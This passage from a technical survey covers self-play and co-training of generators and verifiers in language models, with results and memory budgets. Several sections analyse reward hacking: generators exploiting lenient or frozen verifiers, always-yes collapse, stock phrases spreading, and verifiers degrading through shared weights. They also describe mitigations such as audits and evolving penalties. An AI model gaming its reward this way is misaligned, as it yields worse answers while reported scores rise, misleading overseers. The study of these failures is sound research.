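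Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed set of human answers limits the performance their method can reach. In this experiment, OpenAI's models had produced the dialogues in the dataset, so the limit was the quality of those models' answers rather than human performance.

### Adversarial imitation with a separate discriminator

SPIN is closely related to adversarial imitation learning, in which an agent learns to act so that a discriminator can't distinguish its behaviour from an expert's. Generative adversarial imitation learning, the method Chen and colleagues cite for comparison, trains separate networks for the two roles. Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, does the same for language-model agents with a method called InversePRM. The game is

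min over π, max over r: E_expert[r(s, a)] − E_π[r(s, a)]

where s is the history so far, a is the next action and r is the reward that the discriminator assigns.

The discriminator learns Q(s, a), the total reward to expect from an action onwards, instead of learning r directly. It recovers the reward of a single step as Q(s, a) − γQ(s′, a′), where s′ and a′ are the next history and action. It learns to classify expert steps as 1 and the agent's steps as 0, and the agent then trains to choose actions with a high Q. The agent's steps come from all its earlier versions, which should make training less likely to cycle. SPIN uses answers from only the latest two rounds.

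Choudhury tested InversePRM with a 3-billion-parameter agent on ALFWorld, a text game with household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. The agent's success rate rose from 64.9% to 82.8% after one round and 86.6% after two, close to the expert's 91.0%. Plain imitation of the same 10,000 demonstrations reached 63.4%. Choudhury explains that an imitator struggles once it does something the expert didn't, whereas InversePRM lets the agent practise recovering from its own mistakes.

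### An error-maker against a critic

SPIN ends with a better generator and no separate verifier. Self-Play Critic, which Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present in *SPC*, reverses this: the verifier is what the game is meant to produce. Two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct play against each other, one inserting errors into solutions and the other looking for them:

1. Another language model, the solver, writes a correct solution in steps.
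2. The error-maker rewrites one step so that it contains a mistake.
3. The solver continues several times from the original step and several times from the altered one. The altered step enters the game only if the solver succeeds at least 75% of the time from the original and never from the altered version.
4. The critic judges the altered step. If it finds the error, it gets +1 and the error-maker −1. If it accepts the step, the rewards are reversed.

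For example, the error-maker might change 17 × 4 = 68 to 17 × 4 = 58. If the solver sometimes corrects the slip and still reaches 408, the step is invalid and the error-maker gets −1. This check replaces a human label for the step. When Chen and colleagues left these failed attempts out of the error-maker's training, the share of its altered steps that derailed the solver fell to 12.1%, from 21.5% before any self-play.

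Before the game, both players learn from PRM800K, a collection of human step labels, with GPT-4 helping to write the training examples. During the game, the critic also sees correct steps, because otherwise it could win by rejecting everything.

The table shows results on three benchmarks, using single steps, half of which are correct. The ProcessBench column gives average recall, and the other columns give the percentages of correct steps accepted and errors caught.

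| Critic | ProcessBench | PRM800K, correct | PRM800K, errors | DeltaBench, correct | DeltaBench, errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-play | 70.8 | 67.8 | 74.2 | 45.9 | 64.0 |
| Round 1 | 76.8 | 59.4 | 86.1 | 68.4 | 49.3 |
| Round 2 | 77.7 | 74.8 | 76.9 | 68.2 | 52.8 |

On ProcessBench, most of the gain came in the first round. In that round the critic also began rejecting more steps on PRM800K and accepting more on DeltaBench, which contains longer reasoning. After the second round, the critic was better than the original on PRM800K at both catching errors and accepting correct steps. On DeltaBench it still caught fewer errors than before self-play, and its higher average came from accepting more correct steps.

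The second round worked only after Chen and colleagues changed the opponents. At first, the updated error-maker played the updated critic and fooled it 13.2% of the time. Training on those games lowered the ProcessBench score from 76.8 to 72.0, possibly through overfitting. They then matched the updated error-maker against the original critic, which it fooled 32.5% of the time. Training the original critic on data from both rounds gave the score of 77.7 in the table.

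At test time, the critic checks each new step, and the solver rewrites a rejected step up to five times. The critic is never used to train the solver. With Qwen2.5-32B as the solver, checking steps this way raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 78.0% to 83.0%. A majority vote over five solutions gave 82.0%, and combining the vote with the critic gave 85.2%.

### Problem-setter against solver

In a third kind of self-play, one role, the setter, writes problems, and the other, the solver, tries to solve them. In an early version for robots, the setter earned a reward whenever the solver failed, which creates an incentive to set impossible tasks.

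*Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by rewarding the setter only when the solver's answers partly agree. One model plays both roles, given only a prompt naming a topic, such as algebra word problems. The setter writes a question, the solver answers it four times, and each answer that matches the majority earns a reward of 1. The setter earns 1 if some but not all of the answers agree. It earns nothing if all four are the same, which suggests the question is too easy, or if all four differ, which suggests it is too hard.

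If the running example had five samples instead of four, with three answers of 398 and two of 408, the setter would earn its full reward. The solver would be rewarded for answering 398, even though that answer is wrong. The setter's reward measures disagreement among the answers, so it would be the same whether the majority was right or wrong.

For programming, the setter writes five unit tests along with the problem. The solver's reward is the share of tests its program passes, and the setter earns 1 if the program passes some tests but not all. The setter can therefore get the full reward for an easy problem with one faulty test, because a correct program would pass only the other four.

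The table shows accuracy for models with 3 billion parameters. The format-only run rewarded the solver just for presenting its answer correctly.

| Training | Multiplication | Algebra | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1 | 44.0 | 32.0 |
| Format reward only | 82.6 | 55.3 | – |
| Solver trained, setter not | 93.4 | 56.3 | 34.3 |
| Setter trained every 5 steps | 94.8 | 60.0 | 39.1 |

On multiplication, training only the solver produced about nine tenths of the improvement. The two roles share weights, so this still changed the setter's questions somewhat. Training the setter seems to help more in algebra and programming, but those tests have only 100 and 123 problems. Each score is also the run's best on the test set within 100 steps, which favours methods whose results fluctuate.

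The setter's questions did get harder, going from 563 + 247 − 189 at the start to 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111 after 20 steps. The printed solution to the later problem rounds 3.69 down to 3 and gives 235, but the correct answer is about 235.69. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot correct a mistake the model makes consistently.

### Absolute Zero: Python as the referee

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) restricts the tasks to programs, which restores something close to the rules of a board game. Every task consists of a program, an input and the output the program produces. The solver sees two of these and has to infer the third. When the task is to predict an output, the setter writes only the program and the input, and Python runs the program on that input to find the answer.

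Suppose a program multiplies its two inputs. Python runs it on 17 and 24 and returns 408. A solver that answers 398 every time gets no reward, however confident it is. The same program can also provide the reverse task of finding inputs that produce 408. The pairs (17, 24) and (12, 34) would both work, and Python can check either one.

One model plays both roles. If p is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed, the setter's reward is

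r_setter = 1 − p if 0 < p < 1, and 0 otherwise

The reward is 0.8 for a task that the solver gets right once in five attempts, 0.2 for one that it gets right four times, and zero for an impossible task. The formula therefore gives the highest reward for tasks that the solver solves only rarely, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty.

Training without any outside questions raised the overall scores of coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points. A 7-billion-parameter coding model also improved by 15.2 points on mathematics, although it had practised only on its own programming tasks. Zhao and colleagues report that a Llama model trained this way occasionally wrote disturbing chains of thought. The reward does nothing to discourage them because Python checks only the result.

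### INFUSER: rewarding questions that help

A question can be hard because it is ambiguous or its answer key is wrong, so a hard question isn't necessarily useful. *INFUSER* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) rewards the setter according to whether a question would improve the solver on 800 labelled science questions, rather than how hard it is.

The setter and the solver start as the same model but have separate weights. In each iteration, the software first works out the direction in which the solver's parameters should move to do better on the 800 questions. The setter then reads passages from science textbooks and writes questions with answers. The solver attempts each one eight times and earns 1 whenever it matches the setter's answer. From these attempts, the software computes the update that each question would cause and scores the question by

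s(q, a) = cos(g_dev, Γ(q, a))

where g_dev is the direction for the labelled questions and Γ(q, a) is the update from question q with answer a. A positive score means that training on the question should help, and a negative score means that it should do harm. The setter trains on these scores and the solver on its own rewards.

Nothing checks the setter's answers directly. If the setter gives 398 as the answer to 17 × 24, the solver earns its reward for writing 398, even though the correct answer is 408. The labelled questions provide an indirect check, because learning false arithmetic should tend to make the solver worse at answering them.

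The scores are tiny and noisy, and plain GRPO would rescale even meaningless differences to a standard deviation of 1. INFUSER therefore divides by the sum of the group's standard deviation and the average standard deviation across groups. If a group's standard deviation is a tenth of the average, its advantages have a standard deviation of 0.09.

In single runs with an 8-billion-parameter model, INFUSER raised the mathematics average by 7.2 points. A frozen setter of the same size gave 2.6, and a frozen setter with 32 billion parameters gave 3.3. This is good evidence for training the setter, but two other results weaken it:

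- Training the solver directly on the 800 labelled questions, with no setter, gave 6.1 points. Over three runs, INFUSER's gain on mathematics and physics averaged 5.4 points with a standard deviation of 2.8, so its lead over direct training could be chance.
- With a 4-billion-parameter model, the average over all benchmarks was 33.5 with a trained setter and 33.2 with a frozen one. When INFUSER had only 100 or 200 labelled questions, it did worse than the frozen setter.

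With direct training, the model mostly memorised the labelled questions, scoring 86.5% on them and 38.4% on 9,038 others from the same source. INFUSER scored 41.9% on the labelled questions and 39.2% on the others. The setter therefore prevented memorisation, but it improved accuracy on unseen questions by only 0.8 percentage points.

The setter's scores fell close to zero within about 20 iterations. To find out why, Chen and colleagues froze the solver, and the scores rose from 0.00045 to 0.00082. So the setter could learn, but in normal training the solver quickly learns whatever helps it, and the setter has to find new weaknesses. A low score in such a game may therefore not mean that training has failed. GPT-5.4's lead over the untrained 8B model on the setter's questions, graded against the setter's own answers, also grew from 5.0 to 13.6 points during training, which suggests that the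 questions improved.

### R-Zero and G-Zero: drift and open-ended tasks

R-Zero (2025) also has a setter and a solver, but it takes its labels from a majority vote. In *INFUSER*'s rerun of R-Zero, the relative gain in mathematics and physics fell from 17.7% with a 4-billion-parameter model to 9.1% with an 8-billion-parameter one. Absolute Zero's gain fell from 24.2% to 16.1%, while INFUSER's stayed at about 21%.

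A vote also limits training to questions with short, comparable answers. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, designed a replacement for open-ended requests such as essays and advice. The setter writes a request q and a hint h. The solver, a separate model, answers without the hint, and the setter's reward is based on how much less likely the hint makes that answer:

δ = (1/T) Σ_t [log π(a_t | q, a_<t) − log π(a_t | q, h, a_<t)]

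Here a_t is the token at position t of the unaided answer and T is its length. Suppose the unaided answer is the four tokens "340", "+58", "=" and "398", and the hint is that 17 × 4 is 68. If the hint lowers the probability of "+58" from 60% to 5% and leaves the other tokens' probabilities unchanged, δ is log(12)/4, or about 0.62. An obvious hint earns little reward because it barely changes the probabilities. The software subtracts penalties for long hints and repeated requests.

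The solver then answers again with the hint, and DPO trains it to prefer the hinted answer to the unaided one. The solver should eventually write such answers without the hint.

However, δ measures how much a hint changes the answer, not whether it improves it. If the solver had correctly answered 408, a false hint that 17 × 4 is 58 could earn just as much reward, and DPO would then favour the worse answer. Huang and colleagues prove that an idealised version of the method approaches the best possible generator, but their error bound includes a term for pairs in which the hinted answer isn't better, so the guarantee is useful only if most hints improve the answer. They also train the solver only on the half of the pairs with the lowest δ, partly because hints with a large effect may give the answer away.

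The table compares the methods on Qwen3-8B-Base. The overall average covers seven measures, four of which concern instruction following.

| Training | Chat | Following instructions (strict) | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.9 | 43.1 | 10.4 | 7.2 | 34.0 |
| R-Zero | 8.0 | 37.6 | 14.9 | 13.3 | 32.6 |
| G-Zero, round 1 | 9.1 | 42.3 | 12.2 | 11.4 | 35.0 |
| G-Zero, round 2 | 8.5 | 43.8 | 11.2 | 12.4 | 35.4 |

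R-Zero improved most at mathematics but became worse at following instructions, a form of drift that its own reward can't measure. However, the overall average overstates the harm. If chat, instructions and mathematics counted equally, R-Zero would score 23.4, compared with 23.5 for the untrained model and 24.7 for G-Zero after two rounds.

G-Zero's improvements are small and uneven. Its second round lowered the scores for chat and AIME 2024. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, however, the chat score fell from 24.1 to 23.9 in the first round and rose to 27.9 in the second. Two rounds are too few to show where the scores would level off.

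### Do setter–solver systems train a verifier?

These systems differ most in what decides whether the solver did well:

| System | What judges the solver | What earns the setter a reward |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Questioning Language Models | Majority vote, or the setter's unit tests | Mixed results |
| Absolute Zero | Python | A low but non-zero success rate |
| R-Zero | Majority vote | Questions near the limit of the solver's ability |
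| INFUSER | The setter's answer key | Expected improvement on labelled questions |
| G-Zero | Nothing; training prefers the hinted answer | A hint that changes the solver's answer |

Other systems get feedback from different sources. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains a setter and a solver for search questions, using feedback from an external search environment. *SPELL* and *J-Zero* (2026) add a judge as a separate role.

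Setter–solver systems can reasonably be counted as generator–verifier co-training. When a majority vote over the solver's answers sets the reward, the verdicts change as the solver is updated. A setter that writes unit tests or answer keys determines the solver's reward as directly as any verifier, and it trains alongside the solver. Even a setter that writes only questions determines which weaknesses affect the solver's reward.

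The argument against is that a judge can change without being trained to judge better. The Python interpreter doesn't learn, and training on majority votes doesn't teach the model to recognise when the majority is wrong. In *Self-Questioning Language Models*, the setter's reward for writing tests doesn't depend on whether the tests are right. Training these systems doesn't produce a verifier that could check another model's answers, whereas training Self-Play Critic does.

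The objection is stronger for some systems than for others. Absolute Zero is ordinary reinforcement learning with a fixed checker and an adaptive supply of questions. R-Zero and the vote-based version of *Self-Questioning Language Models* are self-rewarding designs that also have an adaptive supply of questions. INFUSER comes closer to co-training a verifier, because outside labels influence which answer keys the setter learns to write. SPELL is a clearer case, since judging is one of the roles it trains.

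## How the reward goes wrong when the verifier is fixed, updated or shared

A generator can earn more reward without giving better answers. If the verifier is fixed, the generator can do this only by writing more of the answers that the verifier overrates. If the two share weights, the reward can also rise because the verifier has become more lenient. Updating the verifier helps in some experiments and fails in others, depending mostly on where the new labels come from and how often they arrive.

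### When a fixed verifier's mistakes lower accuracy

Suppose a careless checker for 17 × 24 looks only at the last digit, so it accepts both 408 and 398. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* analyses checkers of this kind, which accept every right answer and some wrong ones. Let p be the share of the generator's answers that the checker accepts, and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. True accuracy is then p(1 − q). As training raises p, accuracy falls whenever

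p × (rate of increase of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of increase of p)

The left side is the accuracy lost because a larger share of accepted answers is wrong, and the right side is the accuracy gained because the verifier accepts more answers. If p rises from 0.70 to 0.80 while q rises from 0.43 to 0.60, the reward goes up but accuracy drops from 40% to 32%.

Whether q rises depends on how the parameters connect the different kinds of answer. Write s_G, s_H and s_N for the directions in parameter space that most increase the log-probability of right answers, accepted errors and rejected answers. In an idealised version of training, with exact gradients and very small steps, q grows exactly when

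q‖s_H − s_G‖² + (s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) > 0

The squared term is never negative. For fixed directions, it grows with q because common errors contribute more to each update. The other term is positive if learning to prefer right answers to rejected ones also increases the preference for accepted errors over right answers.

In the simplest case, a question has one right answer and one wrong answer, and the model has a separate parameter for each. The condition then reduces to 2q − 1 > 0. The generator drifts towards whichever answer it already writes more often, so it improves only if it writes 408, the right answer, more often than 398.

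Language models use the same parameters for many answers, so the tipping point isn't always one half. In simulations where errors initially made up 10% of accepted answers, reward and accuracy both improved. At 30%, accuracy rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* also reports an extreme case with Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model. The task was to replace a series of digits according to given rules, but the checker looked only at the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with a wrong beginning and the right ending. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of the answers, but only 2.2% were right. The setup made this outcome likely because the hints supplied the exploit and half of the accepted answers were already wrong at the start.

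The checker's error rate alone is therefore a poor guide to the danger. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) kept the rate of wrongly accepted answers fixed and varied how many questions accepted the same wrong text. Rewarding a text on one question also makes it more likely on others. When the updates for different questions point in similar directions, the text spreads if it earns reward more often than the model's average answer. For example, suppose a stock phrase earns reward on half of the questions where the model uses it. The phrase spreads while the model passes 40% of questions, but becomes less common once the model passes 70%.

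This suggests that a trick that works on every question is more dangerous than lucky errors that differ from one question to the next. Padding is one such trick. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, generators learned to add unnecessary citations when the verifier checked only whether an explanation was sufficient.

The true labels never enter the training run, so its records look the same whether 398 is right or wrong. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* proves that a monitor with only those records can't detect when the verifier has accepted a wrong answer. It also proves that no correction based on them, including penalties such as KL, can guarantee fewer errors without sacrificing right answers.

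Outside checks can break this deadlock. The study audited some of the accepted answers and added a correction to each update that made the audited errors less likely. To avoid slowing the rise in acceptance, it first removed the part of the correction that pointed along the reward gradient. Accuracy reached 97.2% with every accepted answer audited and 95.2% with a quarter audited. The theory assumes that the verifier stays fixed and never rejects a correct answer.

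### The extra route through shared weights

With separate weights, the generator's expected reward is the average of V_φ(x, y) over its own answers. If the two roles share all their weights, φ = θ, and the product rule splits the gradient of this average in two:

∇J(θ) = E[V_θ(x, y) ∇ log π_θ(y | x)] + E[∇V_θ(x, y)]

The term with log π_θ is the ordinary policy gradient. The term with ∇V_θ is zero for a fixed verifier, but in a shared model it trains the verifier to give higher scores to whatever the generator already writes.

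Suppose the generator gives the answer 408 in 40% of its attempts and 398 in the rest, and the verifier scores these answers 0.9 and 0.3. The average reward is 0.54. If the generator learns to always answer 408, the reward rises to 0.9. It also rises to 0.9 if the generator learns nothing and the verifier starts scoring 398 at 0.9.

Most recipes block the leniency part with a stop-gradient, which means that the software treats the scores as constants when it computes the update. Nothing in the update then aims to make the verifier more generous. But the update still changes θ, and the verifier computes its scores from θ. After a step of size η in direction g, the score of an answer changes by approximately

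η ∇V_θ(x, y) · g

The stop-gradient doesn't make this product zero. Depending on the product's sign, the verifier may become stricter or more lenient about a given answer, and its scores can get worse even though the objective doesn't reward this. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* therefore distinguishes a change in the scores, which any shared update causes, from a loss of the verifier's ability to rank good answers above bad ones.

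The side effect can occur in any design with shared weights, but it matters most when the verifier's scores feed back into the reward. In V1, the generator's reward comes only from unit tests, so a more lenient verifier can't inflate it.

### Self-verification with and without safeguards

*Soft-SVeRL* tested a closed loop on requests with several requirements, such as writing exactly three bullet points about Paris without the word "travel". A separate model turned each request into a checklist. The generator, Cohere's 7-billion-parameter Command R7B, then judged whether its own answer met each item, and its reward depended on the share of items that passed. The benchmark, IFEval, has 541 requests whose requirements a program can check, so a lenient verifier can't raise the score.

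Without safeguards, IFEval accuracy fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps. *Soft-SVeRL* attributes this to "always-yes collapse", in which the verifier passes nearly every item. Collapse alone doesn't explain the drop, because if every answer passes every item, all rewards are equal and GRPO gets no learning signal, so the model should stop improving but not get worse. Worse answers must also have scored higher before the scores converged. Since both roles start from the same weights, the verifier may overrate most the answers that the generator is most likely to write.

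The stabilised version adds four safeguards:

- **Repeated votes.** The model judges each item three or eight times, which makes the reward less noisy.
- **Outside labels.** The model also trains as a verifier on a fixed set of answers whose checklist items have known labels. These labels give the verifier a standard that doesn't depend on its own opinion.
- **Replay.** The model's recent answers join the verifier's training data with pseudo-labels. With eight votes, an item counts as met if at least six votes are "yes" and as unmet if at most three are. The software leaves out items with four or five.
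- **A penalty on "yes" votes.** When an answer fails at least one item, training makes the verifier less likely to say "yes" to the items of that answer that received any such votes.

The penalty comes from the formula for the best generator under a KL penalty, in which an answer's probability is proportional to π_ref exp(V_φ/β). The gradient of a good answer's log-probability with respect to the verifier's weights is

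(1/β) × (∇V_φ(good answer) − E[∇V_φ(generator's answers)])

Making good answers more likely therefore requires the verifier to lower its scores for what the generator typically writes. This penalty is the leniency part of the shared gradient with its sign reversed. Applying it to every answer would also punish good ones, so *Soft-SVeRL* applies it only to answers that failed. The penalty still affects requirements that those answers did meet, which may be why a heavier penalty worked less well.

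| Verifier | Training steps | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 73.9 |
| The model itself, no safeguards | 400 | 55.1 |
| Frozen copy of the starting model | 200 | 73.8 |
| The model itself, outside labels, 3 votes, heavy penalty | 100 | 74.8 |
| Same, lighter penalty | 100 | 75.6 |
| Same, with replay | 100 | 76.3 |
| Same, with 8 votes | 100 | 77.0 |
| Separate 20-billion-parameter model | 200 | 82.4 |
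| Separate 20-billion-parameter model | 500 | 84.2 |
| Rule-based checker | 500 | 88.9 |

The frozen copy neither helped nor hurt, which suggests that sharing the weights caused the collapse, although the two runs had different lengths. Each improvement among the stabilised runs amounts to about four of the 541 requests, so it is uncertain how much any single safeguard contributed.

The headline figures of 77.0% and 84.2% aren't a fair comparison between shared and separate weights, because the separate verifier had nearly three times as many parameters and its generator trained for five times as many steps. The 82.4% result at step 200 is a closer match, but its generator still trained for twice as many steps. All the stabilised runs used outside labels, so they don't show that a model can keep its own judgment accurate without them.

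The separate verifier wrongly accepted about 28% of unmet requirements on answers from the starting model, but training with it still gained 10 points. This fits the analysis of fixed verifiers, which predicts that training can work despite frequent errors if the generator doesn't learn to produce more of the answers that cause them.

### Frozen and shared judges in image generators

The runs in *Soft-SVeRL* differ in several ways besides sharing. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* isolates the effect of sharing with a 2 × 2 experiment on Scale-RAE, an image generator that includes a language model able to judge images. One verifier uses the language model's raw score for "yes" when prompted with whether the image matches the prompt. The other, a control, adds noise to the image's internal representation and measures how well the model can remove it. Each verifier runs on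 either the original weights or the current ones. All four versions train the same parameters with a stop-gradient, so for each verifier, only the weights used for scoring differ.

The table shows results after 2,000 steps. GenEval tests whether images contain what the prompt specifies. The last column measures the variety among images for one prompt, on a scale where the original model scores 1.

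| Verifier | Weights used for scoring | Change in GenEval, points | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match to prompt | Original | −7.6 | 0.91 |
| Match to prompt | Current | −9.4 | 0.85 |
| Noise removal | Original | −0.3 | 0.60 |
| Noise removal | Current | −0.2 | 0.56 |

Most of the loss occurred even with the frozen judge, so freezing its weights doesn't prevent reward hacking. The images looked normal and varied but departed from their prompts. A cat that should have been looking out of a window faced the viewer, and a truck became a van. In blind comparisons, people thought the original model's images matched the prompt better than the frozen-judge model's in 68% of decided cases, and better than the shared model's in 74%. They saw little difference in visual quality.

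The extra 1.8 points lost with shared weights could have a cause other than a worse judge, so the study also tested the judge directly. It prepared 300 prompts before training, each with a good and a bad image, and measured how often the judge scored the good one higher. This ranking accuracy, known as AUC, is 0.5 for random guessing. The frozen judge stayed at 0.812, while the shared judge fell to a median of 0.630 over five runs.

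In every run with shared weights, the model's own score also moved further from the outside scores than in any run with the frozen judge. If sharing made no difference, the chance of the runs separating this completely would be 1 in 252. Because of the stop-gradient, no part of the update could have directly optimized for a worse judge, so the judge got worse as a side effect of training the generator.

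### Staleness and retraining

The frozen judge's AUC never changed, but its scores became much less useful. The study measured the correlation between the judge's ranking of the generator's latest images and the ranking by a panel of three outside scoring models, where 1 means identical rankings. This correlation fell from 0.76 to 0.18 during training, a drop that a test on old examples would not have shown.

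Retraining the judge on its own labels for current images helped only briefly. Over five rounds of 2,000 steps, the best agreement with the panel fell from 0.50 after the first refresh to 0.19 after the fourth.

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, offer a theory that helps explain why the source of the labels matters. They consider a separate verifier that retrains on the generator's answers, which lets the generator influence the verifier without sharing any weights. Suppose U(x, y) is the true quality of an answer and the retraining minimises the squared error between V and U. A generator that took the retraining into account would maximise

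V(x, y) − k(x, y) × (V(x, y) − U(x, y))

Here k measures how much correcting the verifier on this answer would reduce the scores it gives the generator overall. If the verifier assigns a score of 0.9 to the wrong answer, 398, and k is 0.5, the effective reward is 0.45. The next retraining would remove part of the gain from exploiting the error.

Ordinary training omits this correction and optimizes for the full 0.9. Gauthier and colleagues call the result "alignment collapse": the generator produces answers that exploit the verifier's errors, and retraining on those answers reinforces the errors. In their small-scale tests, collapse was most likely when the verifier was too simple to represent true quality. Adding a penalty that approximates the missing correction prevented collapse in simulations and in an experiment with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

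The formula also suggests why refreshing a verifier on its own labels is weak. If the verifier's scores replace the true quality, V − U is zero and the refresh corrects nothing.

Retraining on fresh outside labels works better. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. In each round, this large model labelled new answers to 1,000 requests, a much smaller reward model learned from the labels, and the generator trained against the small model. Reward hacking decreased over the rounds, especially when the small model trained on labels from all rounds so far instead of only the latest. But for most methods the gains slowed after the third round, and some hacking remained after the fourth in every variant.

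Retraining once may not help at all. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a 35-billion-parameter model to reply to people seeking mental health support, using a reward model that had learned from clinical psychologists' preferences. The reward model's scores kept rising during training, but results on MindEval, an outside benchmark, peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37. Eventually, about 60% of replies began with "Okay". In a parallel experiment on creative writing, almost every story eventually contained the word "galactic".

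They then retrained the counselling reward model to remove the weaknesses they had found. They added about 15,000 pairs to the original 30,000, each pairing a reply that had none of the known faults with one that had at least one. A new generator trained against the improved model hacked it too, mostly in new ways. The reward model's accuracy on test data had barely changed, from 78.48% to 78.61%, and did not indicate that the model could still be hacked. Cooper's frozen verifier had also collapsed despite a good test score.

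This result contradicts the claim that retraining a verifier fixes reward hacking, but it doesn't test co-training. The new reward model stayed frozen while the new generator trained, so the reward model could become out of date again. The added data may also have preserved some of the old reward model's errors, because the preferred replies had to be in the top quarter of that model's scores.

Baldo and colleagues' own method, Dynalize, does update the reward during training. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent replies and looks for suspicious habits that the reward model seems to favour. It can add one new rule each time, and a smaller model then checks every reply against the current rules. The generator's reward is

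r(x, y) = V(x, y) − 0.5 × (number of rules broken)

The software drops a rule once none of the sampled replies breaks it. With these penalties, the MindEval score ended at 3.80 instead of 3.37, and the creative-writing score at 60.5 instead of 54.8. The method can only react to habits that have already appeared, and it needs capable outside models to spot them.

Frequent updates therefore seem to matter as much as new labels. Cooper's co-trained verifier, which avoided the collapse, was updated with new labels at every step. The votes behind the consensus trap are also frequent, but they don't help when the model is consistently wrong, because they contain no outside evidence.

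### Sparse outside scores as a repair

*Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* combines a frozen judge with a few outside scores. For the first 250 steps, the judge uses the generator's changing weights so it can follow early changes in the images. The software then saves a copy of the judge and uses it for the rest of training.

Locking the judge removed 89% of the extra divergence between self-score and panel score that sharing had caused. But the panel's rating of the images fell by 0.54 in standardised units, almost the same as with a judge frozen from the start. The remaining loss came from exploitation, which locking can't stop. Replacing the judge's score with the panel's on one image in 16 reduced the fall to 0.03. With shared weights, the rating fell by 0.59 with the same number of outside scores, and by 0.27 even when a quarter of the images had them.

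A KL penalty could not replace the outside scores. When the penalty was weak enough for the model to learn as much as it did with those scores, the panel's rating still fell, and stronger penalties prevented most of the learning. The exploited images were already plausible under the original model, so keeping the generator close to that model couldn't specifically discourage them.

The complete method gets outside scores from the panel for the images that the current judge scores furthest above the saved copy's score. It uses the panel's scores to estimate a correction for other images in the same group. It also has the locked judge score noisy versions of each image, which makes it harder to earn reward through a quirk of the finished image. With outside scores for about one image in 16, the GenEval score reached 60.2%, compared with 49.5% before training and 44.9% with a locked judge and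 no outside scores.

Outside scorers have blind spots too. When the panel scored every image, the generator reached only 51.5% on GenEval, although the panel's own rating improved most in that run. Using a separate vision-language model to check every image against its prompt gave 56.0%. More outside scores therefore don't guarantee better results if the generator starts exploiting the scorer's weaknesses.

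### How far the image results apply to text

According to *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, freezing the verifier and adding sparse outside scores could in principle be applied to a generator that produces its output one token at a time, because both steps use a single score for each finished output. Scoring noisy images has no direct equivalent in such a generator, though a verifier could score unfinished outputs instead. The study tested only two image generators, neither of which generates token by token, so it gives no evidence that the repair works on text.

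The experiments with Cooper and the counselling reward model clearly show that generators can exploit a frozen verifier in text. Self-rewarding language models can also reinforce their own errors. In *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that rewards based on a model's confidence tend to be too high for its confident mistakes, and that the resulting drift towards excessive rewards made training unstable. They reduced this drift by combining rewards from several different models, whose errors are less closely tied to the generator's. But a reward based on confidence rises automatically when the generator becomes more confident, so this result doesn't show that a judge has lost its ability to compare answers.

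Evidence for that kind of damage is weaker in text models. The collapse in *Soft-SVeRL* is consistent with it, but IFEval measures the generator's answers, not the verifier's ability to rank a fixed set of answers. Several text models with shared weights kept or improved their judging skill. URPO's verifier still judged well after its scores were used as rewards. In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, the judge's accuracy barely changed over three rounds, even without further outside labels.

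The image judge had no training in judging during reinforcement learning, so nothing counteracted the side effects of the generator's updates. URPO and the stabilised version of *Soft-SVeRL* included such training. The step-judging model also lacked it, but went through three rounds of DPO instead of thousands of reinforcement learning steps, so damage may have had less time to build up.

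## What each design costs in memory and computation

Training a verifier takes memory for its weights and time to produce its judgments, and a design that uses little of one may use a lot of the other. A single model in two roles needs the least memory but may generate hundreds of judgments per question. PRIME's verifier generates no text but takes up more memory than a second generator would.

### A memory budget for 7-billion-parameter models

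The estimates below assume that every model has 7 billion parameters and that training uses Adam, the usual optimiser, which keeps two running averages for each parameter. A common setup uses 2 bytes for the parameter, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the parameter and 4 for each average. The total is 16 bytes per parameter, or 112 GB per trained model. A frozen model needs only the 2-byte parameters, or 14 GB. The estimates leave out the working memory for reading and writing text, which grows with the length and number of answers.

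| Design | Trained models | Frozen models | Total (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key only | 1 | 0 | 112 |
| Separate frozen verifier | 1 | 1 | 126 |
| Two models, both trained | 2 | 0 | 224 |
| One model in two roles | 1 | 0 | 112 |
| Implicit verifier and its reference | 2 | 1 | 238 |
| Self-rewarding with GRPO | 1 | 0 | 112 |
| Self-rewarding or self-play with DPO's loss | 1 | 1 | 126 |
| Self-play with separate setter and solver | 2 | 0 | 224 |

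Each reference model used for a KL penalty adds 14 GB. *RL Tango* uses a small penalty, so its total is 252 GB if each of its two models has its own reference. PRIME trains without a penalty and needs its reference only to compute the verifier's scores.

The implicit verifier needs the most total memory of any design in the table. Yuan and colleagues call its rewards "free" in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* only because they don't require collecting step labels. Cui and colleagues found two ways to reduce the total. One is to use the generator's own probabilities from just before the update as the reference. Training computes these anyway, so the frozen copy isn't needed and the total falls to 224 GB. Training rewards were similar with either reference.

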